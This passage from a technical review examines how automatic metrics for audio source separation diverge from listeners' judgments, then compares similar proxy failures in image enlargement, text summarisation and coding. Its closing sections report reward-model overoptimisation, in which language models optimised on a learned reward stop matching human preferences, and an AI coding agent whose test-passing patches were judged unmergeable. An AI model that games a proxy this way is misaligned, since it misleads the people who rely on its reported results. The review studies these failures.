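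Researchers have to ask about each fault separately to find out which faults listeners mind. Rumbold and colleagues asked for separate ratings of artefacts and of sound left over from other instruments, but their data are too noisy to settle the question.

### Systems that generate the sound

The bake-off didn't include systems that generate a new recording. Bereuter, Stahl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Objective Evaluation Metrics for Generative Singing Voice Separation Models*, tested two of them alongside three mask-based systems. One generative system turned the mixture into singing step by step. The other passed the output of a mask-based system through BigVGAN, a network that rebuilds a waveform from a spectrogram.

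Thirty people from the audio community, including engineers and doctoral students, heard clean vocals, each followed by a separated version, and rated the degradation from 1 to 5. Each of the 250 five-second separated clips received 12 ratings. The system with BigVGAN had the highest average rating of the five systems, clearly above the mask-based system that supplied its input, so rebuilding the voice had made it sound better to listeners.

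Bereuter and Sontacchi give these Spearman correlations with the ratings:

| Score | Mask-based systems | Generative systems | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDR | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| SI-SDR | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| MERT distance | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

SDR agrees with listeners about as well on the mask-based systems as it did on the bake-off vocals, but hardly at all on the generative ones. The low figure for all five also suggests that SDR ranks the two types in the wrong order. A researcher who used it to choose between masking and generation could easily reject the output that people prefer.

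Small mismatches in the waveform probably explain why an output can have a low SDR and still sound good. Bereuter and colleagues found that, on generative systems, two scores that compare spectrograms and ignore the exact alignment of the waveforms had correlations of about 0.7 with listeners' ratings.

The evidence covers only two generative systems and one kind of sound. Bereuter and colleagues also compared many scores on the same 250 clips, so the scores that did best probably look somewhat better than they are. The MERT distance did well again on the bake-off ratings, which is reassuring, but those ratings contain no generative systems, so its most useful result, the one on generative systems, still needs repeating.

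### When the leading systems are close

Contests are a harder test of SDR because the leading systems are all good. *The Sound Demixing Challenge 2023* (2023), the organisers' report on a music separation contest, describes a listening test of systems from the three teams with the highest SDRs. Seven music professionals, including singers, producers and sound engineers, made 583 pairwise comparisons using short segments from ten songs. Some segments contained the extracted instrument, and others contained the song with that instrument removed, so that listeners could hear any part of the instrument the system had missed.

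| Team | SDR | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| SAMI-ByteDance | 9.97 dB | 24.01 |
| ZFTurbo | 9.26 dB | 24.36 |
| kimberley_jensen | 9.18 dB | 24.79 |

The listener ratings come from TrueSkill, a method for ranking players from match results. Listeners ranked the three systems in the reverse of their SDR order, so the SDR winner came last. But each rating has a standard deviation of 0.78, as large as the gap between first and last. Under TrueSkill's usual settings, a gap of that size means the top-rated system would win only about 55 per cent of its comparisons with the bottom one. The organisers considered the three systems practically tied and split the prize equally.

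In almost 600 comparisons, seven professionals showed no clear preference for the system with an SDR lead of 0.8 dB, or about 17 per cent less error energy. This isn't good evidence that the higher SDR made the music sound worse. Producers tended to favour kimberley_jensen, while the musicians and the one educator favoured SAMI-ByteDance, but with so few people this difference could easily be chance.

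*On loss functions and evaluation metrics for music source separation* (2022) reports an earlier experiment with an even smaller gap. Listeners rated systems trained with five different losses, on four songs per stem. The best-rated loss had an SDR about 0.1 dB below the highest. The paper calls this remarkable because a gain of 0.1 dB is often enough to claim a new record. The sensible conclusion is that a 0.1 dB difference in either direction is too small to matter to listeners, even when it sets a record.

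### What SDR can still be used for

SDR is still useful for comparing mask-based systems on the same songs and stem when the gap is large. If SDR drops by several decibels after a code change, something has almost certainly broken, and no listening test is needed to detect it. SDR is more trustworthy for vocals than for drums or bass. It is a poor basis for choosing between systems less than about 1 dB apart, and a worse one for comparing a mask-based system with a generative one.

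SDR can be a poor guide to how individual clips sound, even where it matches listeners' ratings on average. In *Perceptual Errors in Music Source Separation*, Sarkar, Moomijan and colleagues (2025) ran a listening study on three tasks: splitting songs into six stems, separating lead from backing vocals, and separating duets. They sorted the failures into three types of error. SDR generally followed the ratings, but some errors bothered listeners much more than SDR indicated, and some outputs sounded better than their scores suggested. Because the researchers deliberately included many clips with poor scores or ratings, the study can't show how common these exceptions are. They recommend reporting the types of error and the spread of scores along with the average.

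Results from music may not apply to text queries. Someone who asks for the vocals of a pop song will nearly always get mostly vocals, so metallic edges and missing treble are often the most noticeable faults. If artefacts bother these listeners more than leakage, that may be because the leakage is already faint. With a text query, someone who asks for tap dancing can get a typewriter instead, and then has little reason to care how few artefacts the sound contains. Music tests rarely include this kind of failure, and *Stem Discovery*'s listening test excluded one source of it by using only instruments that two separate methods had both detected in the song.

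## Automatic measures of whether the right sound came out

A listener can immediately tell a typewriter from tap dancing, but an SDR of −15 dB doesn't show whether a system asked for tap dancing returned the wrong sound or a badly damaged version of the right one. Researchers have therefore developed measures that test more directly which sound came out. Some check a label that the system attached to its output. Others compare the output with the words of the query, run a speech recogniser on it, or predict how listeners would rate it.

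### Scoring the label along with the sound

Class-aware SDR comes from the 2025 DCASE Challenge, a contest in recognising everyday sounds, which used it to grade separation and labelling with one number. In this task, the system gets no query. It receives a recording from several microphones and has to return each target sound on its own track, with a label such as "cough" or "dishes" from a fixed list. The evaluator matches each output to the reference with the same label and computes its improvement in SDR. Every sound the system missed and every label it wrongly added gets 0 dB, and the score is the average.

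Suppose a mixture contains tap dancing and typing. A system improves the dancing by 12 dB and the typing by 10 dB, but labels the dancing "hammering". Best-fit matching ignores the labels and gives a mean of 11 dB. Class-aware SDR counts 10 dB for the typing and 0 dB for the dancing. If the evaluator divides by the number of sounds in the mixture, the score is 10 / 2 = 5 dB. But the wrong label produces two errors, a missed dancing sound and a false hammering sound. Counting both errors along with the correct typing gives 10 / 3 = 3.3 dB.

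*Metric Analysis for Spatial Semantic Segmentation of Sound Scenes* compares these two divisors, which differ in whether extra labels lower the score. Suppose a system labels both sounds correctly, improves each by 10 dB, and adds a third track labelled "telephone" although no telephone rang. Dividing by the number of real sounds still gives 10 dB. Counting the false label as well, as the contest did, lowers the score to 6.7 dB.

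Class-aware SDR has a different problem when the system swaps two labels, so that the dancing track is labelled "typing" and the typing track is labelled "dancing". Both labels belong to the mixture, so the metric registers no labelling error. It compares each track with the wrong reference and produces a very low number, which could equally come from poor separation. The paper therefore proposes a variant, CASA-SDR (class and source-aware SDR), which first pairs outputs with references by best fit, then checks the labels and gives any swapped sound 0 dB.

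To compare the scores, the researchers took 500 artificial mixtures with three target sounds each, assumed perfect separation apart from some added noise, and introduced labelling errors:

| Labelling error | Best-fit SDR | Class-aware SDR | CASA-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label missing | 10.00 dB | 6.67 dB | 6.67 dB |
| One label wrong | 10.00 dB | 6.67 dB | 6.67 dB |
| Two labels swapped | 10.00 dB | −0.68 dB | 3.33 dB |

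Label changes do not affect best-fit SDR. The −0.68 dB score implies that the two swapped tracks scored about −6 dB each. The middle row is slightly inconsistent with the paper's stated default for class-aware SDR, which uses the larger divisor. That would give 20 / 4 = 5 dB, so the 6.67 dB must come from the smaller divisor (20 / 3).

The paper argues that class-aware SDR penalises swaps too heavily. CASA-SDR is clearly more informative for a developer deciding whether to fix the labelling or the separation. But a strongly negative score seems fair when a user asked for the sound of dancing and received typing, and CASA-SDR penalises that result no more than a missed sound.

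The choice between the two scores hardly matters on real contest entries. When the researchers used the same divisor for both, the scores never differed by more than 0.05 dB on the best entry, the weakest entry or the organisers' baseline. However, an output can have a label that belongs to the mixture and still fit a different reference better. This happened to 23 of the best entry's 2,527 apparently correct outputs, 81 of the baseline's 2,364 and 82 of the weakest entry's 1,278, so the rate ranged from under 1 per cent to over 6 per cent. Most of these swaps occurred in mixtures with similar sounds, such as a hair dryer and a vacuum cleaner, although the paper says this finding needs more investigation.

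### Two sounds of the same class

The 2025 contest allowed each label only once per mixture, but real scenes often contain two people talking or two dogs barking. Matching by label is then ambiguous, because either voice could belong to either "speech" reference. *Class-Aware Permutation-Invariant Signal-to-Distortion Ratio for Semantic Segmentation of Sound Scene* (Nguyen, Yasuda and colleagues, 2026) solves this by trying every pairing within a class and keeping the best, but never pairing across classes. If a mixture contains two voices and a dog, and the system returns one voice with an improvement of 8 dB and the dog with 10 dB, the missed voice counts as zero and the score is (8 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 6 dB. When no class repeats, the score equals the original class-aware SDR.

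They tested the score on 3,000 artificial mixtures, of which 1,200 contained sounds of the same class. They combined labelling and separation models from different stages of training, and the score rose when either model improved. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the score is valid, because the score is built from label accuracy and SDR. They didn't compare it with listeners' ratings.

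Pairing by best fit within a class is fair in this task, where the only label for a voice is "speech", but it would be unfair with more specific queries. If a user asks for the older woman and then the younger one, a system that swaps them can still get a perfect score. Both versions of class-aware SDR also need clean references and a fixed list of labels. They use SDR to score every output that passes the label check, so they have all of SDR's weaknesses.

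### Comparing the output with the query

The CLAP score depends only on the embeddings of the output and the text query, so it needs neither references nor a list of labels. *A Reference-free Metric for Language-Queried Audio Source Separation using Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining* (2024) proposed it, under the name CLAPScore, as a measure for separation by text query. If the query is "tap dancing" and the output is clean typing, the two embeddings should lie far apart, however well the system has separated the typing.

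The score is calculated without the mixture, so it can't be used to check whether the output contains *all* of the dancing, or even dancing from this clip. A system that returned three clean taps out of forty, or a recording of some other dancer, could get a high score. The score can also be fairly high when nothing has been removed, because a mixture of tap dancing and typing contains tap dancing. The version of MARS-Sep that apparently returned its input unchanged still had more than half of OmniSep's CLAP score.

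The 2024 paper says CLAPScore allows a more fine-grained evaluation, but later comparisons with listeners' ratings are discouraging. Shi and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between CLAPScore and people's overall ratings. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. It was 0.490 for speech, 0.487 for music and 0.367 for other sounds. Even for speech, CLAPScore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

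Some of the figures for individual aspects look doubtful. The correlations with recall and precision are 0.431 and 0.283 for both speech and other sounds, so somebody may have copied two cells of the table. The correlations with the overall ratings don't share this problem.

The same paper lists average CLAP scores and listener ratings for many systems, and the two sometimes disagree widely. On professionally recorded music, the open-source system Demucs had a CLAP score of 0.15 and the commercial system AudioShake 0.29, but listeners rated them almost equally, at 4.26 and 4.28 out of 5. In a task where the query described a speaker, for example as female, SoloAudio had the highest CLAP score of nine systems but the second-lowest rating. One possible reason is that both voices in a conversation match a caption about speech fairly well, so the score reflects how typical the speech sounds but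 not who is speaking.

The picture is better for everyday sounds:

| System | CLAP score | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| FlowSep | 0.21 | 2.65 |
| CLAPSep | 0.23 | 2.92 |
| AudioSep | 0.25 | 2.88 |
| SoloAudio | 0.25 | 2.97 |
| SAM Audio | 0.31 | 3.59 |

The CLAP score ranks the worst and best systems correctly here, although it doesn't distinguish AudioSep from SoloAudio. SAM Audio had an advantage, because it generated eight candidates for each query and used the CLAP score to help choose one. The score therefore seems usable for spotting large differences between systems on everyday sounds and for flagging clips where the output is probably a different sound altogether. It is a poor basis for claiming an improvement of a few thousandths, such as MARS-Sep's.

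### Counting the words a recogniser gets wrong

If the wanted sound is speech, an evaluator can run a speech recogniser on the output and compare the transcript with what the person really said. The *word error rate* is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words that the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words spoken. Suppose the speaker says "leave the keys on the table", and the transcript reads "leave the cheese on table". One replaced word and one missing word out of six give an error rate of 33 per cent. If a second voice saying "call me tomorrow" has leaked into the output and the recogniser transcribes that too, the three extra words raise the rate to 83 per cent.

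Intelligible leftover speech raises the word error rate sharply even if it has little energy, and a system that extracts the wrong speaker gets nearly every word wrong. Measuring the word error rate requires only a transcript, not a clean recording, so researchers can use it on real conversations.

A large signal-level gain may hardly change the word error rate. In the speech enhancement experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, training on squared error raised SI-SDR by more than 10 dB but lowered the word error rate by less than one percentage point. The recogniser was already robust to most of the noise, so removing it made little difference to the transcript.

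The same experiment shows that word error rate can fail to reflect poor sound quality. The recogniser did almost as well on the output of the PESQ-trained network as on the untreated recordings, although listeners rated that output worst. The artefacts in that output apparently didn't obscure the words.

In other cases, word errors showed damage that another score did not reflect. For example, Peng and colleagues' system erased consonants after it was trained on DNSMOS. Word errors can also support a disputed score, as they did in Scheibler's test of the 512-tap filter.

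Other tests of this kind check whether a second program can identify the speaker or detect a particular sound in the output. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) object in *SAM Audio Judge* that the results depend heavily on the choice of that second program and don't measure artefacts or naturalness. A recogniser trained on noisy speech would tolerate leftover noise that another would not. For the tap dancing clip, an evaluator could check that a sound detector finds dancing and no typing. This would be a sensible test for gross failures, but a detector that reliably picked up faint keystrokes would have to solve much of the separation problem itself.

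### A judge model for separation

Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on people's ratings of separated sounds. The model, SAM Audio Judge, takes the mixture, the output and the query, and predicts ratings from 1 to 5 for recall, precision, faithfulness and overall quality. The mixture gives it the information needed to detect missing taps, which the CLAP score lacks.

To qualify, raters scored 40 clips that experts had already scored, and 128 people passed. They also answered five questions about how hard each separation was: how many unwanted sounds there were, how much they overlapped with the wanted one, how loud they were, how easily a listener could confuse the two, and how difficult the task was overall. Three people rated each clip, and the researchers kept only clips whose ratings were all within one point of each other. This left about 76,700 clips for training and 17,150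 for testing.

The outputs came from ten separation systems, and most were rated either 1 or 5 for recall and faithfulness. A model trained on such data would have few examples of partial failure to learn from. The researchers therefore deliberately damaged some outputs, for example by deleting stretches of time or bands of frequency, to get more ratings in the middle of the scale.

Before training the judge on human ratings, they trained it to detect when the output was the wrong sound. They took artificial mixtures with known sources and presented either the requested source or a different one from the same mixture as the "output". The judge had to predict whether the requested sound was present. In the running example, the query "tap dancing" would sometimes be paired with the dancing and sometimes with the typing.

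This first stage raised the judge's correlation with people's overall ratings from 0.863 to 0.883 for speech, from 0.741 to 0.791 for music and from 0.767 to 0.815 for other sounds. More ratings didn't help much beyond a certain point. Without the first stage, going from 150 to 310 hours of rated audio changed the correlation from 0.745 to 0.741 for music and from 0.730 to 0.767 for other sounds.

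### How closely the judge follows people

Wang and colleagues compared the judge with four baselines, including the CLAP score, an SDR estimator and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The SDR estimator is a model that they trained to guess the SDR of an output without a reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model from Google that accepts both text and sound, and they gave it rating instructions and a few scored examples. They also tested the judge and the CLAP score on a second set of ratings, which came from side-by-side comparisons of systems on real recordings. These are the Pearson correlations with people's overall ratings:

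| Measure | Speech | Music | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First test set* | | | |
| CLAP score | 0.490 | 0.487 | 0.367 |
| SDR estimator | 0.336 | 0.369 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.487 | 0.351 | 0.462 |
| SAM Audio Judge | 0.883 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| *Second test set, text queries* | | | |
| CLAP score | 0.274 | 0.347 | 0.351 |
| SAM Audio Judge | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.536 |

The judge's music figure on the first set is slightly uncertain. The main comparison gives 0.815, but two other tables in the paper give 0.791 for what appears to be the same model. In the version of the comparison that Shi and colleagues published, 0.791 is the music figure for faithfulness, so someone may have mixed up two cells. Both figures are far above the baselines.

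The SDR row needs care, because it shows how well a *guess* at SDR agrees with people. The estimator's guesses correlated with the real SDR at 0.923 for speech but only 0.681 for music and 0.665 for other sounds. If its mistakes are unrelated to the ratings, dividing one correlation by the other estimates how well the real SDR would have done:

0.336 / 0.923 = 0.36 for speech

0.369 / 0.681 = 0.54 for music

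0.181 / 0.665 = 0.27 for other sounds

Real SDR would therefore probably beat the estimator on music and other sounds, but would still be well behind the judge. The estimator also agreed with people mostly on precision. For speech, its correlation was 0.403 with precision and 0.004 with recall, so it gave almost no information about whether part of the requested voice was missing.

The comparison with Gemini is partly unfair. Its instructions, printed in Shi and colleagues' appendix, swap two definitions. They define "precision" as how much the wanted sound resembles the original, and "faithfulness" as how well the system removed the other sounds. Gemini's precision ratings for speech had a correlation of only 0.169 with people's ratings, but people had rated a different quality. The mistake affects the overall rating less, since the instructions for that rating describe all the faults together.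 The result also applies only to a 2025 model with one set of instructions, and is weak evidence of what newer general-purpose models could do.

Results on the first test set probably overstate the judge's accuracy as well. Wang and colleagues discarded clips on which raters disagreed, and the 357.9 hours they report after doing so include the test clips. Raters are likely to disagree most often where a fault is subtle, such as a faint keystroke that one person notices and another doesn't, so removing those clips makes the ratings easier to predict. The second set also contains real recordings and some commercial systems whose outputs weren't in the judge's training data, so the lower correlations there are probably a better guide to how it would perform in practice.

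The drop is largest for everyday sounds, the category that includes tap dancing. Again assuming a normal distribution, the paper's rank correlations imply that the judge ranks two outputs the same way people do in about 79 per cent of pairs on the first set and 68 per cent on the second. The CLAP score does so in about 67 and 62 per cent. On real recordings, then, the judge is only modestly better than the CLAP score in this category.

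The judge does better when researchers average its scores over many clips. Shi and colleagues tested three sizes of SAM Audio on six tasks, for 18 pairwise comparisons. Excluding ties, the judge's averages ranked the two sizes in the same order as the listeners' averages in 14 of 16 comparisons. The CLAP score did so in 7 of 13, about chance level. The comparisons aren't independent, and many of the differences are tiny, but the result is encouraging because most papers need to decide between similar systems.

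### What a high correlation can hide

For recall in speech, the judge looks almost perfect by Pearson correlation (0.943) but mediocre by Spearman correlation (0.573), which uses only ranks.

Both figures reflect the way the ratings cluster at the ends of the scale. A model can get a high Pearson correlation simply by separating the total failures from the complete successes. Spearman's correlation suffers because so many clips share a rating. Suppose a share p of the clips have a rating of 1 and the rest have a 5. A judge that gives every clip a slightly different score, and puts all the failures below all the successes, has made no mistake, but its Spearman correlation is only

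√(3p(1 − p))

With p = 0.1, this is 0.52. So 0.573 isn't evidence of a poor judge, nor is 0.943 evidence that it can distinguish a recording with one missing word from one with three. The correlations with precision are easier to interpret. For everyday sounds they were 0.775 (Pearson) and 0.734 (Spearman), so the judge seems to detect degrees of leftover sound.

It is less clear how the judge copes with sounds that resemble each other. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the difficulty of a separation from the mixture and the query alone. They then sorted SAM Audio's outputs by predicted difficulty and looked at people's ratings:

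| Predicted difficulty | Recall | Precision | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 4.08 | 3.98 | 3.96 | 3.72 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.54 | 3.80 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 4.02 | 3.33 | 3.81 | 3.27 |
| 4 (hardest) | 3.79 | 3.02 | 3.53 | 2.89 |

Precision falls by almost a point from the easiest to the hardest clips, while recall falls by only 0.3, so harder mixtures mainly cause the system to leave in more unrequested sound. A judge is therefore most useful if it can detect leftover sound in hard mixtures, but the paper reports the judge's correlations only across all difficulty levels combined. A researcher who wanted to use the judge on a mixture of tap dancing and typing would first need to compare its scores with listeners' ratings on similar pairs.

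Another version of the judge also accepts other kinds of query, such as a marked region of the video or a marked stretch of time. The ratings used to train it came from the text-only judge rather than from people, and the researchers then removed examples where that rating disagreed with a CLAP score. Any systematic error in the text-only judge could therefore carry over to this version. On the second test set, the correlation for everyday sounds was 0.440 with a visual query alone, lower than with text.

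### When the measure also picks the output

Researchers soon also used the judge to choose among a model's outputs. SAM Audio starts from random noise, so it can produce several different outputs for the same query. Wang and colleagues report that having the judge pick the best of eight raised overall quality from roughly 3.2 to 4.2. They call these "human-aligned scores" but don't specify whether people or the judge gave them.

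If the scores come from the same judge that picks the output, much of the gain is automatic. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's scores for one mixture had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, picking the highest of eight would raise the average score by about one point, even if the differences between the outputs were pure noise. If the scores came from people instead, the same gain would be excellent evidence that the judge picks better outputs.

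Shi and colleagues provide firmer but more modest evidence. They compared outputs picked by the judge with outputs picked by the CLAP score, using the *net win rate*, the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. Elsewhere in the paper they define this as a listening-test result. The judge's choices had a net win rate of 0.17 for speech, 0.19 for speakers, 0.15 for everyday sounds and 0.09 for music. For individual instruments, tested on both clean studio recordings and noisy ones, it was only 0.01. These results support using the judge to choose between outputs, but they can't confirm a gain of a full point because they don't include a comparison with a random choice.

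Another test confirms that selecting outputs by the judge's score can improve what people hear. Wang and colleagues set five thresholds for the judge's overall score and had people rate 100 outputs that passed each one. The average human rating rose with each stricter threshold. This is the right kind of check because the raters had no part in the selection.

The trouble starts when researchers use the same score to select an output and to report its quality. SAM Audio normally chooses among eight outputs for a text query by a weighted sum of the judge's score and the CLAP score. When the user instead marks *when* the sound occurs, it chooses the output whose active periods best match the marked ones. Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of query:

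| Task | Query | Judge's score | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | Text | 4.11 | 3.32 |
| | Marked times | 3.27 | 3.54 |
| One speaker | Text | 4.08 | 3.63 |
| | Marked times | 3.26 | 4.08 |

Anyone who relied on the judge would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which kind of query to use. The judge scored text queries more than 0.8 points higher than marked times in both tasks, but listeners preferred the outputs from marked times. For everyday sounds, those outputs had a net win rate of 26 per cent over the outputs from text queries.

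Selection is probably part of the explanation, since only the text-query outputs had to get a good score from the judge before anyone graded them. The judge may also have had too little information, because it received a text description of the target in both cases, and "woman speaking" doesn't specify which woman the user had marked. The table can't separate these causes. Scoring a randomly chosen output for each text query would show how much of the judge's preference came from selection.

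The CLAP score is even less independent in this work. Shi and colleagues used it to discard training captions that didn't match their sounds, to help choose among the finished outputs, and to report results. Nguyen and colleagues trained their separation network on almost the same class-aware formula they propose for evaluation. Both decisions have good practical reasons, since a measure that identifies better captions or outputs is worth using.

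But every such use makes the measure less informative as a test. The CLAP score, the word error rate and the judge's ratings are all proxies, like SDR. The CLAP score can miss absent taps, the word error rate can miss a metallic voice, and the judge can miss faults that the raters rarely encountered. Training or selecting on a measure favours outputs whose remaining faults are the ones it misses. A researcher who has chosen outputs with SAM Audio Judge can still use the CLAP score or word errors as a partial check if they played no part in the choice. The check is only partial because outputs that mislead one measure can also mislead others. Alavi and Williamson's attack on SSL-MOS, for example, also raised the ratings of two other judge models. To find out whether the typing had gone, the researcher would need new ratings from people.

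## The same failure in images, text and code

Researchers who work on images, text and computer code have also checked their scores against fresh human judgments, and they found similar gaps:

| Task | Proxy | Intended goal | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound separation | SDR | The requested sound, complete, alone and undamaged | Listening tests |
| Enlarging images | Pixel error | A picture that looks good and shows what was really there | People's choices between outputs, and their ratings of invented detail |
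| Summarising text | A learned reward | Summaries that people prefer | New human preferences |
| Fixing software | Automated tests | A change that the project would accept | Review by its maintainers |

### Enlarged photographs

Image *super-resolution* turns a small picture into a larger one. If each side becomes four times as long, the system replaces every pixel with 16, and many different sets of 16 would shrink back to the same original pixel. The system fills in the detail using what it has learned from other pictures.

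The traditional score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the output and the original large picture, and 255 is the highest pixel value in an ordinary image file. If the pixels are typically off by 10, the MSE is about 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 dB. Like SDR, PSNR measures squared error against a single reference, point by point.

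Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, compared peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) with people's preferences. They ran seven super-resolution models on 312 pictures from five test sets, showed people two versions of the same picture at a time, and asked which looked better. At least 15 people judged each pair. For every picture, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' PSNRs and their popularity with viewers.

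| Test set | Average correlation | How often PSNR picked people's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| DIV2K | −0.079 | 19% |
| RealSR | −0.116 | 5% |
| DRealSR | −0.355 | 1% |
| Set5 and Set14 | −0.204 | 6% |

A random choice among seven models would pick the favourite 14 per cent of the time, and PSNR did worse than that on most of these sets. Su and colleagues attribute this to the perception-distortion trade-off, since squared error rewards a blurry average of the possible originals.

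PSNR used to match human ratings more closely. On BSD-SR, an older collection of outputs from early models, Su and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.945 between the two. The formula is the same, but the early models made cruder errors, which lowered both PSNR and human ratings.

*DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop with a much larger set of ratings. Each of its 14,000 outputs received at least 13 ratings, and 10,000 of the outputs came from diffusion models and similar systems that generate detail starting from noise. The correlation between PSNR and the ratings was 0.630 for the other outputs and 0.257 for the diffusion outputs. Across 51 scores of many designs, the median correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.27. For singing, SDR likewise agreed with listeners fairly well on mask-based systems but hardly at all on generative ones.

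The correlations in *DISRQAD* are positive, while those in the table are negative. This may be because Kukuzei and colleagues pooled different pictures, while Su and colleagues compared versions of the same picture. Pooling different pictures can raise a correlation, as pooling songs can.

In both experiments, people judged how good the pictures looked, which is only half of the goal. Kukuzei and colleagues' raters saw neither the small input nor the original, so they could give top marks to a picture full of attractive invented detail. These results show that PSNR is a poor measure of attractiveness, but they leave open whether it is a good measure of faithfulness, which a comparison with the original ought to capture.

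### A building that became a rock

Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, tested faithfulness directly. They shrank 90 photographs and had six generative systems restore them. Then 200 people compared the 540 results with the originals and rated each for hallucination, meaning content that the system had lost, altered or invented, from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). The raters had to ignore differences that were only in sharpness or noise.

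PSNR had a Spearman correlation of only 0.162 with these ratings. In one of the paper's examples, PSNR was higher for an output in which a building had turned into a rock formation. This is the closest image equivalent of the high-scoring tap-dancing clip that still contains the sound of a typewriter.

Ryou and colleagues' own measure uses a model that can answer questions about pictures. The model first writes questions and short answers about the original, such as "What stands on the hill?" and "a building". It then calculates the probability of each answer given the original and given the restored picture. Suppose the average log-probability of the answer's words falls from −0.3 with the original to −2.8 with the restored picture, which is a drop in probability from 74 to 6 per cent per word. The difference for that question is 2.5, and the measure averages these differences over all the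 questions.

The model also writes questions about the restored picture and checks the answers against the original, which catches invented content. These two directions roughly correspond to recall and precision in sound separation. The combined score had a correlation of 0.618 with people's ratings, compared with 0.497 for the same model's direct rating from 1 to 5.

The improvement over PSNR is large, but Ryou and colleagues built both the measure and the benchmark, and they tested only generative systems. They also trained a small network to predict the measure and used it to improve a super-resolution model. The model's hallucination score improved, but this result is less convincing because the small network had learned to predict that same score.

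Pixel error can still be a useful measure when only one output looks right. The *ICME 2025 Grand Challenge on Video Super-Resolution for Video Conferencing* (2025) found very weak correlations between PSNR and people's ratings on two of its tracks, but strong ones for screen content, where viewers need to read text. Many arrangements of hair can look convincing in an enlarged beard, but a misplaced stroke may turn one letter into another.

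### Summaries trained on a learned reward

A model's predictions of people's preferences can also become a proxy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early and influential case. People compared pairs of summaries, and a *reward model* learned to predict which one they would prefer. A language model was then trained to write summaries with a higher predicted reward. The reward model stood in for human judges, as models such as DNSMOS do in speech enhancement.

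The researchers again asked people to judge the summaries, this time at different degrees of optimisation. The summaries improved at first. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

This happened even though reward models of this kind can be quite accurate on ordinary summaries. The labellers agreed with each other 66.9 per cent of the time, and the paper's 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with them nearly as often. The declining curve comes from an earlier reward model, so the later one may have held up under more optimisation.

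Asking people at every stage of training is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in their place. Smaller proxy models learned from the gold model's preferences, and the researchers could calculate both rewards as optimisation went on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy, to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a network to capture fully.

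For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting model, and d measures how far training has moved the model, calculated as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting models. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of its training data.

To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

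α − β log d − β = 0, which gives d* = e^(α/β − 1)

At that point the gain is βd*. The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β, which is at e × d*, or about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Training beyond that point leaves the model worse than when it started. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example:

| Distance d | True gain R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.61 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 2.72 |
| 4 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 1.25 |
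| 7.39 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.78 |

The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so stopping at a distance of 2 instead of 2.72 loses only about 4 per cent of the possible gain. Going on to 9 loses all of it and more. The loss doesn't show in the proxy reward, because its fitted curve has a much smaller β and keeps rising.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also shows that the constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so researchers can predict the peak gold score for sizes they haven't tried. But the prediction requires gold scores for some models, and in real use those scores are people's judgments.

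Some newer methods train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted these methods too, using GPT-4's choices in place of people's. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall more strongly than it supports this exact formula. Correcting for answer length, which models easily exploit, did not prevent the decline.

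More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, the researchers generated up to 8,192 answers, kept the one with the highest proxy reward, and looked for the number of answers at which the gold reward peaked. The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M). If it were proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40 per cent. Log M, which allows faster growth, fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571).

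SAM Audio selects outputs in the same way when it picks the best of eight. If no two candidates tie, choosing the best of N corresponds to a distance of

d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

which is 1.1 for eight candidates and 2.8 for 8,192. Picking from eight is therefore fairly mild pressure, which may be one reason why it helped. Peng and colleagues' speech system, which lost more and more words as training on DNSMOS continued, looks like a case from the falling side of the curve. Nobody has measured the whole curve for sound separation with listeners, and the gold models used for text are themselves only stand-ins for people.

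### Code that passes the tests

Software tests seem a better proxy than SDR or PSNR because they run the program and check what it does, so a solution can pass even if it looks nothing like the reference. But a project's maintainers also want readable code with its own documentation and tests, and passing the existing tests doesn't guarantee any of these.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared these two standards. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human developers' tests 38 per cent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, or proposed code changes, and judged none ready to merge.

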